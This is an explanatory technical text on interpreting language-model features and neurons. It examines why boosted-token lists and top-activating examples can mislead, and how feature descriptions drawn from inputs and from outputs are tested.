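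Scores are also hard to compare between sets, because some sets scored higher than others across many features. Set size does not seem to explain this, since the 413 base forms of verbs, such as " take", scored lower than the 216 past-tense forms. Bloom and Lin also limited these tests to the 5,000 features with the highest skewness, which excludes the features that lean most strongly towards suppressing tokens.

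### Two features that ten tokens misrepresent

Feature 4467 is a partition feature. Its boosted tokens on Neuronpedia are "nor", "facebook", "sorry", "subject", "cause", "united", "reply", "john", "else" and "negative". They have no common topic, but none of them starts with a space. Bloom and Lin split the feature's full histogram into tokens with and without a leading space, and the two groups separated clearly, with those lacking a space on the boosted side.

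The pattern was already visible in the ten most boosted tokens, which all lack a leading space. Only 34 per cent of GPT-2's tokens lack one, so ten tokens drawn at random would all lack one about once in 47,000 draws. The ten most suppressed tokens, such as " Clause" and " Labour", all start with a space. But people tend to read a list of words for its meaning and can easily overlook a missing space. The two lists also differ in capitalisation, which fits Bloom and Lin's finding that partition features often combine the two properties.

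One of the feature's automatic labels on Neuronpedia is "paragraph separators that come in pairs". If that label is right, the boosts make sense, because a word at the start of a new paragraph has no space before it. A second automatic label refers to numbers and dates, so the labels alone don't show whether the first is right.

For feature 89, the enrichment test pointed to the whole set of 2,775 all-capital tokens, and the histogram confirmed that the feature boosts many of them. Its top ten tokens on Neuronpedia could suggest a narrower group, either two-letter codes or names of states. They are " WA", " HI", " MI", " FL", " DE", " SC", " SEA", " FR", " ON" and " NET". Eight have two letters, and the first six are postal abbreviations for American states. Bloom and Lin also looked at passages where the feature is active. It seemed to improve the model's predictions before all-capital text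 in general, including text not made up of two-letter tokens.

A list of the top ten tokens can mislead when a feature boosts thousands of tokens by about the same amount, because small differences then decide which ten come first. These can come from the weight interference described in the previous section, or from the length of a token's unembedding vector, since a longer vector gives a larger dot product. The top ten may then share a property that has little to do with the feature's main effect.

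### Verb forms and the quality of the sets

Feature 5382 had the highest enrichment score in the verb tests, for verbs ending in "-ing". Neuronpedia's short list of its top ten tokens was already accurate, since all ten are such verbs, from " owning" (1.27) to " creating" (1.19). The most suppressed tokens are mostly fragments such as "nex", "rued" and "iolet", with no visible theme. As Bloom and Lin note, a feature's boosted and suppressed tokens are rarely both interpretable.

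The full histogram still revealed errors in one of the verb sets. Bloom and Lin had built these sets with NLTK, a software package that labels parts of speech, and it had wrongly classified " Viking", "Ring" and "String" as "-ing" verbs. The feature did not boost these words, which appeared as outliers at the far left of the set's weights. This means that the feature follows grammar more closely than spelling. NLTK's developers designed the tagger for words in sentences, so it lacks context when it labels isolated tokens.

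Feature 18006 scored highly for two sets, 2,007 past participles and 216 past-tense verbs. This does not show that it has two functions, because most English verbs use the same form for both and the tagger gave each token only one label. It labeled " pledged" a participle and " remained" a past-tense verb, although each can be either. Only verbs with two distinct forms, such as "began" and "begun" or "saw" and "seen", could show whether the feature boosts one form more than the other. Bloom and Lin did not test this, and they treat the case as a warning about overlapping sets.

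### Boys' and girls' names

Bloom and Lin's last test used the 300 most common American names for boys and the 300 most common for girls. Feature 2896 scored much higher for boys' names than for girls', but it is not a feature for boys' names. The ten tokens it boosts most, as listed on Neuronpedia, include " Mr", " businessman", " preacher" and " rapper", and a few names such as " Theodore" and " Rodrigo". The most common boys' names are not among the tokens it boosts most.

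The enrichment score depends on ranks, so a set can score highly without containing the tokens that a feature boosts most. If all 300 names were in the top tenth of the vocabulary, the score would be at least 0.9, even though that tenth would also contain more than 4,700 other tokens. Comparing the enrichment test with the list of boosted tokens revealed a misleading test result here and a misleading list for feature 89.

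The suppressed tokens were more informative, because nine of the ten have to do with women, including " girls", " sisters", " females" and " womb". Bloom and Lin think the feature is often active on punctuation that follows "he" or "his". The evidence suggests that the feature boosts words associated with men and suppresses words associated with women after a man has been mentioned. The three statistics would not have identified it as a suppression feature, because its skewness is not negative.

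Feature 18206 does boost girls' names. Several of the tokens it boosts, such as " Nicole", " Louise" and "Lynn", are girls' names missing from the list of 300. A more complete list would have given a higher score. The test can only find sets that someone has compiled, and incomplete sets lower its scores.

This feature is often active on girls' names, especially on the second token of a name that the tokenizer has split. "Carole" becomes " Car" and "ole", and the feature is strongly active on "ole", but not when "ole" appears alone. It is also active on " Carol", which is a single token. The feature may therefore mark a name the model has just read, and its boosts to similar names may partly reflect GPT-2's tied embeddings. Bloom and Lin leave open which explanation is right.

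## What top-activating examples hide: a BERT neuron and a first-letter feature

The passages on a feature dashboard have the same weakness as its list of boosted tokens, since both usually come from one end of a ranking. Researchers often look for what a feature's top-activating examples have in common and treat the answer as the feature's meaning. For neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, this procedure gives at least three different answers, depending on which text collection the examples come from.

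### Neuron 221

BERT is a 2018 Google language model that fills in missing words rather than continuing a text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through it. For each sentence, they kept the final layer's output at a marker token that BERT places at the start of its input. This output is a vector of 768 numbers. Each number counts as a neuron, and a neuron's top-activating sentences are those that give it the highest values.

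The sentences came from four collections: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 passages from Wikipedia at large, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs such as "Mad World". In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a 1940 air battle or talks about a football stadium. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each list on its own suggests a convincing interpretation of the neuron.

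To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators ten sentences at a time and asked them to mark any shared pattern, whether a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Each set contained the top-activating sentences for a neuron, the top-activating sentences for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or random sentences. Annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top-activating or random. Two people judged each set.

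| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

A neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. The result for random directions is more damaging, since there is no reason to think BERT uses a random direction for anything in particular. A shared theme among the top examples is therefore very weak evidence that a direction means something. Boosted tokens did somewhat better against random vectors in the 2022 study by Geva and colleagues, although the models and tasks were different. The problem persists for SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

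Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the collections, each of which covers a narrow range of English. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy from its vector alone. The collections also differ in how strongly they activate a neuron. When they compared the top ten activations from two collections, the researchers found that the ranges overlapped only 38 per cent of the time. In the other cases, all of one collection's top sentences had higher activations than any of the other's, so pooling the two would have hidden one pattern completely.

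Another cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. Sentences about mathematics, for example, may form a cluster even if text doesn't become steadily more mathematical along any direction. If the cluster lies at the edge of the space, it will still fill the top ten for a direction that happens to point towards it. To test this, the researchers compared how closely the top sentences resembled one another with how closely each resembled its nearest neighbours. The two distributions overlapped more for sets with a pattern (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for sets without one (0.010). The difference is statistically significant, but both overlaps are small, so the researchers' conclusion that the patterns come mainly from local clusters seems too strong.

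A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. The 1 per cent of Quora questions furthest from the rest accounted for 48 per cent of all top-ten places, and a single question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion remained even when the researchers removed the most distant 10 per cent. Some patterns may have come from the annotators, who reported between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction.

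BERT's directions do have some meaning, however. The researchers divided each collection into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often common tokens appeared in each fifth. For 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-and-token pairs, depending on the collection, the token became steadily more common or steadily rarer from one fifth to the next. Chance would give 1.7 per cent. For 1.9 per cent of pairs, there was a steady trend in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. These trends span the full range of activations, so a neuron's ten top-activating sentences can't show them.

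### Twenty examples out of ten thousand

The same selection effect can occur within a single collection. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens, and the 500 with the highest activations all relate to one concept. The top 20 examples will then show only this concept. Someone who reads the dashboard will conclude that the feature represents the concept, even though the other 95 per cent of its activations have to do with something else.

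This can happen even if the concept doesn't account for all of the highest activations. Suppose activations follow a normal curve with the same spread for the concept and for everything else, but the concept's average is higher. The concept fills about 10 of the top 20 places if the averages differ by one standard deviation, and about 19 if they differ by two.

Drawing 20 of the active tokens at random can miss the concept instead. On average only one will show it, and there is a 36 per cent chance that none will (0.95 to the power of 20). It is better to divide the range of activations into bands and draw examples from each. The concept then appears in the highest bands and the other uses below it, as with Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature, whose weakest activations were mostly on other text.

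There is still a good case for giving the strongest examples more weight, because strong activations change the output most. In the estimate by Turner, Wu and Batson, the effect grows with the square of the activation. If the 500 tokens in the example have an activation of 10 and the other 9,500 have an activation of 1, the 500 account for 84 per cent of the summed squares. The top 20 would then be a reasonable summary of what the feature does to the output. If the 500 are only three times as strong as the rest, their share falls to 32 per cent, and the top 20 would leave out most of the effect. The activation histogram on a dashboard helps to distinguish these cases.

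This defence does not help someone who wants to use the feature as a detector, because weak activations on the wrong texts still cause false alarms unless the user sets a higher threshold. Sampling by activation level also misses texts on which the feature should be on but is off, because their activation is zero and every band excludes them.

### A first-letter feature that is off on "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found such gaps by studying a property that a program can check, the first letter of a word. They gave Google's small model Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They recorded the residual stream at the new word and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the first letter from it. For each letter, they then looked for the SAE feature whose encoder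 direction best matched the probe. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind.

For the letter S in one SAE at layer 3, the best match was feature 6510, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the feature is on for most S words and rarely on for others. But feature 6510 is off on " short", although the probe classifies this token correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085 is on instead. It is active on "short", "SHORT" and other variants, so it looks like a feature for one word when judged by its activating passages.

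Feature 1085 also contributes the information that the word starts with S. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but its activation on " short" is about five times as large. It therefore adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510 normally would.

The researchers confirmed this by measuring how ablation changed the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the 25 wrong ones. Ablating feature 1085 reduced this difference far more than ablating any other feature. When they first removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, ablating what was left had no significant effect, so the S component was responsible. The researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has taken over part of the general feature's function.

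### Why sparsity causes absorption

Training an SAE penalises its total activation, and one feature can often rebuild a vector more cheaply than two. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for everything else about the word "short". Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles, so that the model's vector on " short" is p + c. The SAE can rebuild this vector exactly in two ways:

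separate features: 1 × p + 1 × c, total activation 2

one combined feature: 1.41 × (p + c)/1.41, total activation 1.41

The combined feature reduces the penalty by 29 per cent without any loss of accuracy. An SAE that penalises the number of active features would also favour it, because one active feature replaces two. The general S feature must now be off on " short", or the rebuilt vector would contain too much of p. An encoder direction of p − c achieves this, because its dot product is 0 with p + c, the vector for " short", and 1 with p, the vector for an S word without a feature of its own.

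The saving depends on one concept always implying the other, as "short" always implies an initial S. If c often appeared without p, a combined feature would wrongly add p each time. Chanin and colleagues tested this with four artificial features in a 50-dimensional space. When the four occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. When the second occurred only alongside the first, the SAE's first feature was off whenever the second was present, and the decoder direction of its second feature became a mixture of both. Since the true features were known, poor data or a flaw in a language model can't explain the result.

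Feature splitting, a related phenomenon, is less troublesome than absorption. In another SAE, feature 7112 activates on words that start with a lowercase "l" and feature 7657 on words that start with a capital "L". Each has a simple description, and together they cover both cases of the letter. With absorption, by contrast, no simple description of feature 6510 would lead anyone to expect it to be off on " short".

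To measure how often absorption happens, the researchers identified the main feature or split features for each letter. They then collected words that the probe classified correctly while all of these features were off, and estimated the effect of ablating each active feature. A word counted as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect was at least 1.0 larger than the next feature's. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words that were absorbed.

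Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds trained on Gemma-2-2B and smaller sets trained on Qwen and Llama models. Rates were higher in SAEs with more features and in SAEs with fewer features active at a time. The thresholds came from inspecting the data by hand, so the exact rates are somewhat arbitrary. They probably understate the problem, because the measure ignores words shared among several absorbing features and words on which the main feature is only weakly active. The measure also stops working after layer 17. By then, attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model will answer, so ablating a feature at the word has little effect.

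The first letter of a word is an unusually well-defined property, and absorption may be more or less common for less clearly defined concepts. However, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports that many features that seem interpretable fail to activate on text closely resembling their own activating examples, and that the problem is worse in wider SAEs. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for absorption by comparing a feature's encoder and decoder directions. Feature 1085's decoder direction includes the initial S, even though its activating passages point only to one word. Its boosted tokens might not show this, because the feature is at layer 3 and more than twenty layers follow.

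### Starting from the description

Such gaps are easier to find if you start with a description of the feature and test text that fits it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this for neurons in GPT-2 XL in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. OpenAI researchers had used GPT-4 to explain 300,000 of these neurons and scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 per cent.

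The researchers took each explanation to mean that the neuron is active on everything it describes and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each in a sentence. The neuron was active on 64 per cent of them. The researchers also searched a large text collection for strings that activated the neuron, and only 50 per cent of these fitted the explanation. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations assigned to the wrong neurons. One neuron, explained as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

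Within this sample, GPT-4's own scores did not predict which explanations were better (the correlation with F1 was −0.1), partly because all 300 explanations had high scores, so the scores varied little. The scoring method could also miss errors because it used only ten passages, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", then about 99.5 per cent of the time none of the five random passages would contain it, and the false half of the explanation would go untested.

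The same problem affects SAE features. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes software for labelling features, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but random passages would seldom reveal this, because most don't contain "stop" at all. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore look for close negatives, which are sentences similar to the activating ones on which the feature is off. They report that testing with close negatives shows that existing methods tend to write explanations that are too broad and to ignore features with several meanings. They also write each explanation as a list of components and revise it in stages, so that it can describe a feature that responds to more than one thing.

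Two features in *SAEExplainer* (2026) had labels that were far too broad. Neuronpedia described one as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it. The feature was specific to the programming language Dart. The other was labeled as third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases were chosen to show the advantages of the paper's own method, so they are not evidence of how common such errors are.

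A description can also fail in several ways at once, and a single score may hide this. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures:

- Clarity: whether texts that a language model writes from the description activate the feature more strongly than ordinary text does.
- Responsiveness: whether real passages that contain the described concept activate the feature more strongly than passages that don't.
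- Purity: whether the feature's strong activations occur only on the described concept.
- Faithfulness: whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

To measure responsiveness and purity, the researchers draw passages from lower activation levels as well as from the top. A language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept, and they discard the doubtful ones. One feature was active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because real passages with strong activations did mention belts, but clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts mostly writes about clothing.

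Puri and colleagues applied these measures to existing descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many descriptions that scored high on the older prediction test had low purity. The top-scoring tenth were barely better than average for clarity and responsiveness, and worse for purity. The researchers then wrote new descriptions, also from top-activating examples, and obtained much higher responsiveness and purity with slightly lower clarity. This suggests that some bad descriptions come from how researchers prompt and score the model that writes them, rather than from the top-activating examples themselves.

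### Same texts, different effects

Even a perfect account of when a feature is on would not show what effects it has. Suppose two features have the same encoder direction and threshold but different decoder directions. They are on for the same tokens at the same strengths, so no one could tell them apart from a sample of inputs, however large or carefully chosen. Yet one could boost full stops and the other question marks.

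Huang and colleagues tested effects separately, by swapping neuron values between prompts. If certain neurons represent the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers ran similar tests for unit conversion, verb tense and capital cities. Neurons with high-scoring explanations about the relevant concept mostly had no more effect than randomly selected ones. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had much more effect, so accurate information about inputs helps to find neurons that affect the model's answers. But these effects required changing hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which changing just one was enough.

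They also point out that neurons with the same description can have different functions. An early neuron described as responding to numbers may detect that a number is present, while a later one may help to compare two numbers. Similar errors occur with SAE features. The post *automating interpretability with agents 2* reports that 38 per cent of automatic explanations for 50 Gemma-2 SAE features failed a manual check. Some of those explanations described a pattern in the input when the feature's main role was to predict what came next.

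## A business-text feature that promotes "war": describing features from both views

A feature can be on in one kind of text and boost words that seem to belong to another. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is on mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes words about war. Most people would label it "business competition" if they saw only the sentences where it is on.

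A feature that is active in business text can promote "war" because it influences the model's prediction of the next token. In "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war", the first word belongs to a commercial or social dispute, and the model has to predict the second. A feature that is active at "bidding" and raises the logit of " war" would help with that prediction. Someone who saw only the boosted tokens would expect the feature to be active in military history, while someone who saw only the passages would not expect it to promote "war". The researchers offer this as an illustration and do not report how much ablating the feature worsens the model's prediction of "war" in such phrases.

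### Three ways to write a description

Gur-Arieh and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the descriptions and compared three kinds of evidence that this "explainer" could work from:

- MaxAct gives the explainer the passages that most activate the feature. For most features the researchers took existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, after checking on 1,080 features that these did about as well as their own.
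- VocabProj gives it the 50 tokens with the highest logit weights and the 50 with the lowest.
- TokenChange gives it the tokens whose logits move most when the feature is clamped, meaning held at a fixed high activation. The researchers ran the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, with and without clamping, and averaged each token's change in logit over every position. The explainer saw the top and bottom 20.

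VocabProj measures only a feature's direct effect, whereas TokenChange also includes what later layers do with the feature's vector. But TokenChange averages over random text, in which the feature would normally be off. If later layers turned the feature into a boost for "war" only after words like "trade", the boost would barely show in the average.

VocabProj could also have used the encoder direction or the embedding matrix, which both relate to inputs rather than outputs. In a small trial, the researchers tried all four combinations and scored the descriptions on how well they identified activating text. The decoder and the unembedding matrix scored highest in both Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small (27 per cent against 16 in Llama), although the encoder and the embedding matrix might be expected to do better on a test about inputs. The trial covered only 64 Llama features and 24 from GPT-2,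 and the margins of error overlap, so it gives little reason to prefer one combination over another.

For VocabProj, the explainer has instructions to ignore noise and find a cohesive theme, so it will tend to produce one even for a list that has none. People did the same with the random vectors in the 2022 study by Geva and colleagues. This is one reason to test descriptions on the model itself.

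The paper also recommends the output methods because they need little computation. It estimates that describing every feed-forward neuron in Gemma-2 2B takes about 140 times as much computation with MaxAct as with VocabProj, even if MaxAct uses only 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Its estimate for TokenChange is lower still, but this seems too low for a whole model. MaxAct can record every feature in a single run over those 3.2 million tokens, while TokenChange needs a separate run of 1,024 tokens for each feature it clamps, or about 16 million tokens for an SAE with 16,000 features.

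### Testing the input side

For the input-based test, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature if its description is right, and five neutral sentences on unrelated subjects. The researchers run all ten through the model and record the feature's highest activation in each. The description passes if the first five average higher on this measure than the neutral five.

This test is lenient in some ways. A description can pass by any margin, so a single weak activation in one sentence can be enough. The neutral sentences are also unrelated to the description, so unlike the close negatives in the previous section, they can't show that the description is too broad.

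How often a useless description passes by chance depends on the kind of feature. Suppose an SAE feature is on for one token in a thousand and the ten sentences contain 150 tokens. If the description is useless, the feature will be off in all ten sentences about 86 per cent of the time, so both averages will be zero and the description will fail. It will pass only about 7 per cent of the time, when the feature happens to come on more strongly in the right five sentences. A neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so a useless description of a neuron would pass about half the time. A score of 50 per cent is therefore well above chance for a sparse feature but no better than chance for a neuron.

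### Testing the output side

The output-based test uses steering. The researchers clamp the feature at each of four strengths while the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens each, which produces 12 short texts. They produce two more sets of 12 by clamping two random features, one for each set. GPT-4o mini, now acting as a judge, picks the set that best matches the description, and would be right a third of the time by guessing.

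A clamping value that barely affects one feature's output can reduce another's to gibberish. The researchers therefore choose the values so that each feature changes the next-token probabilities by the same amount on average. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over tokens of p(steered) × log [ p(steered) / p(unsteered) ]

The KL divergence is zero if steering changes nothing. The researchers set targets of 0.25 and 0.5. If steering raised the logit of just one token, with an initial probability of 0.1 per cent, that probability would rise to about 7 per cent at a KL divergence of 0.25 and about 13 per cent at 0.5. The researchers also tried targets of 0.5 and 1 on 800 Gemma-2 features, and the scores were similar but the text deteriorated. For example, steering a feature described as relating to purchases produced long runs of the word "purchase".

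Matching the KL divergence makes the comparison between features fair, but it removes information about how much each feature matters. A feature that hardly affects the model at its normal activations is clamped to a higher value so that its effect is as large as the others'. A good output score therefore means that the description identifies what the feature promotes, but the score doesn't measure how strongly the feature promotes it in ordinary text.

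Two of the four clamping values are also negative, although an SAE feature's activation never falls below zero in normal use. For a feature described as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", the texts with positive values were full of epidemics and crises, while those with negative values dealt with films, software and job hunting. For a feature like this, the judge finds little in half of the texts that matches the description.

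GPT-4o mini both writes the descriptions and judges the texts, so if it associates a list of tokens with some theme when writing, it may do so again when judging. The researchers compared the model's choices with those of three graduate students on 100 features, using a statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. The model passed against all three students (p = 0.03), though the test allows it to do slightly worse than a person. Separately, six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features directly. They preferred MaxAct for inputs, VocabProj for outputs and a combination of all three methods for both, although VocabProj's lead on outputs was smaller than expected.

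The most interesting claim about the "war" feature is that it promotes "war" in business text, and neither the input test nor the output test would confirm this. The input test can show that business text activates the feature, and the output test can show that the feature adds war to a continuation of "I think". A description that only listed both topics could score as well as one that connected them. To test the connection, researchers would have to ablate the feature on phrases such as "bidding war", much as Bricken and colleagues ran ablations on Arabic text.

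### What each method gets right

The researchers sampled 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. These are all small models by current standards. Each cell below gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. The margins of error are between 1.4 and 2.9 points. "Combined" means the explainer wrote one description using the evidence from all three methods, and "joined" means the researchers placed the three separate descriptions end to end.

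| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | Combined | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, residual stream | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 57.7 / 66.9 |
| Gemma-2, feed-forward | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 31.6 / 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1, residual stream | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 28.5 / 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1, feed-forward | 56.4 / 49.6 | 20.2 / 48.2 | 25.4 / 53.1 | 62.7 / 51.6 | 39.1 / 55.5 |
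| GPT-2, residual stream | 44.4 / 44.1 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 42.4 / 46.9 |
| GPT-2, feed-forward | 39.7 / 34.0 | 6.3 / 38.3 | 6.1 / 36.5 | 50.2 / 37.1 | 24.4 / 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct, neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

MaxAct beats both output methods on the input test in every row, often by a wide margin. The gap is smallest for Gemma-2's residual stream, where VocabProj comes within 6.5 points without using any text. For GPT-2's feed-forward features, VocabProj and TokenChange score about 6 per cent, roughly what a useless description would get in the example above.

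Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the order reverses on the output test for all models and feature types, but their numbers are less consistent. VocabProj is clearly ahead of MaxAct for Gemma-2's residual stream and for the Llama neurons, and clearly behind it for Llama-3.1's residual stream. In the other four rows the two are within about four points of each other. TokenChange scores above MaxAct in six of the seven rows, though in one by only 0.2 points. Some of its advantage is built in, since TokenChange and the output test both involve clamping a feature and looking at what it promotes.

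If the judge recognises the right set for some features and guesses for the rest, an output score of 49.2 means that it recognised the set for about 24 per cent of features, and 56.5 means about 35 per cent. MaxAct's 35.1 for Gemma-2's feed-forward features is indistinguishable from guessing. The paper's suggested explanation is that feed-forward layers change the residual stream gradually, which makes their features harder to steer, but matching the KL divergence should already compensate for weak effects. Alternatively, these features may need such extreme clamping values that the resulting text no longer reflects their normal function.

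On the input test, the combined description beats each of the three methods in all seven rows. Only a more elaborate version of MaxAct, from the research group Transluce, does better on the neurons, at 89.8. It generates several descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the activations. On the output test, the combined description beats all three methods in only three rows. For the neurons it scores 41.8, four points below VocabProj alone.

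Joining the descriptions gives higher output scores, probably because the judge can match a set of texts to any of the three descriptions. It often lowers the input score, even though the joined description contains MaxAct's description word for word. With several themes to choose from, Gemini may write all five sentences about what the feature promotes and none about what turns it on. The best way to combine the views therefore depends on what the description is for. The paper finds that combinations do best on both tests, but a different combination does best on each.

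### How the two descriptions relate

The researchers also compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma-2 features, counting only descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41 per cent of cases, the two descriptions had much the same meaning. In 23 per cent, VocabProj gave a broader concept than MaxAct. For example, one feature was active on passages about bird species and wildlife activities, while its boosted tokens suggested birdwatching in general.

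In another 23 per cent of features, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, as with the "war" feature. One of these features was active on political events and milestones and promoted units of time such as days, weeks and weekends. In the remaining 13 per cent, the two descriptions had no clear connection. For example, a feature that was active on notable places and organisations seemed to promote words about self-reflection and purpose.

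Agreement is probably less common among features in general. To pass both tests, a description must fit both the feature's inputs and its outputs, which is easiest when the two are alike. Even in this favourable sample, the two views gave different information more than half the time.

### Finding inputs for "dead" features

A feature counts as dead if no text in a collection activates it. MaxAct can't describe a dead feature because it relies on activating passages. In some Gemma-2 SAEs, up to 29 per cent of the features on Neuronpedia are dead. VocabProj and TokenChange still work because they don't need activating passages, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to look for text that would activate dead features.

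For each of 1,850 dead features, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on the output descriptions, and the researchers built another 1,450 prompts from the listed tokens, alone or in random combinations. The tokens included suppressed as well as boosted ones, since a feature might respond to a concept that it then makes less likely. In total, 491 residual-stream features and 85 feed-forward features, or 31 per cent of the sample, activated on at least one prompt. The paper reports a residual-stream rate of 62 per cent, but if half the sample came from the residual stream, 491 would be only 53 per cent.

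One revived feature in layer 23 boosted tokens about games and players. Those tokens led directly to an input that activated it, a line about "Player Agency" and branching narratives. Steering with the feature produced text about tutorials and game balance.

Most of the revivals are less convincing. For 423 of the 576 revived features, the successful prompt was the start-of-text marker followed by a single token. Gemini's sentences revived 70. A lone token at the start of a text is an unusual input, and the paper doesn't compare these prompts with equally short ones made from unrelated tokens, so it is unclear how many of these features respond to the listed tokens and how many respond to any odd prompt. The experiment does show that features are often labeled "dead" only because the text collection lacked the right input.

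### Descriptions from weights, checked by a forward pass

If output descriptions can suggest inputs, a program could use them to guess inputs and keep only the guesses that work. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) do this with WeightLens, a method that needs neither a text collection nor an explainer model. They apply it to transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input instead of rebuilding one set of activations.

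WeightLens first multiplies a feature's encoder direction by the embedding matrix to find tokens that might activate it, and uses its logit weights to find tokens it might promote. It keeps only tokens whose weights are at least 4 standard deviations above the rest in GPT-2, or 4.5 in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.2. It then looks for features in earlier layers whose decoder directions match the encoder direction, and adds to the candidates the tokens that activate those features. Finally, it runs each input candidate through the model and discards any that don't activate the original feature.

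The cut-off is better than always taking the top 50 tokens, because a feature with no outliers gets no description. Some noise will still get through. If the weights followed a normal curve, one or two of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would exceed 4 standard deviations by chance. The final check removes these chance outliers from the input side, but there is no equally simple check for promoted tokens, so they are an optional part of the description.

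WeightLens found confirmed input tokens for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. Its descriptions were scored on the four FADE measures from the previous section, using about 250 features per layer in Gemma-2-2B. They matched or beat descriptions based on activating passages on clarity and responsiveness. The passage-based descriptions scored higher on purity, which suggests that many features with a confirmed token also activate in contexts that the token doesn't cover. Faithfulness, the measure that involves steering, was low for every method. The paper attributes this partly to redundancy, since changing one transcoder feature rarely has much effect when other features play a similar role.

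Some features in Gemma-2-2B's layer 21 link a word to the one that usually follows it, such as "apologize" to "for" and "will" to "be". Like the feature that links "bidding" to "war", they are easy to understand from both views together but could easily be mislabeled from either one alone.

Feature 91 in that layer is harder to describe because its effect can extend over several tokens. It activates on the word "on" and on certain verbs, and contributes to phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". For example, the model continued "shall be conducted on" with "the basis of the results". A list of boosted tokens covers only the next token, and the most likely one may be an uninformative "the". Golimblevskaia and colleagues found the longer pattern by having the model generate 15 tokens and calculating the feature's contribution to each. Most features mainly influenced the first new token,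 but some in later layers also affected several more.

### Explainers that use both views

Neuronpedia now has automatic explainers that use both kinds of evidence. One of them, *np_max-act-logits*, is designed for what its developers call "say" features, which activate just before a particular word and help produce it. Older explainers focus on the most strongly activating token and usually miss this pattern. The new one also receives the feature's top ten boosted tokens and a list of the tokens that came immediately after the strongest activations. For one transcoder feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2, the older method produced the label "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the explainer. The new method labelled it "say 8", because the next token was always "8".

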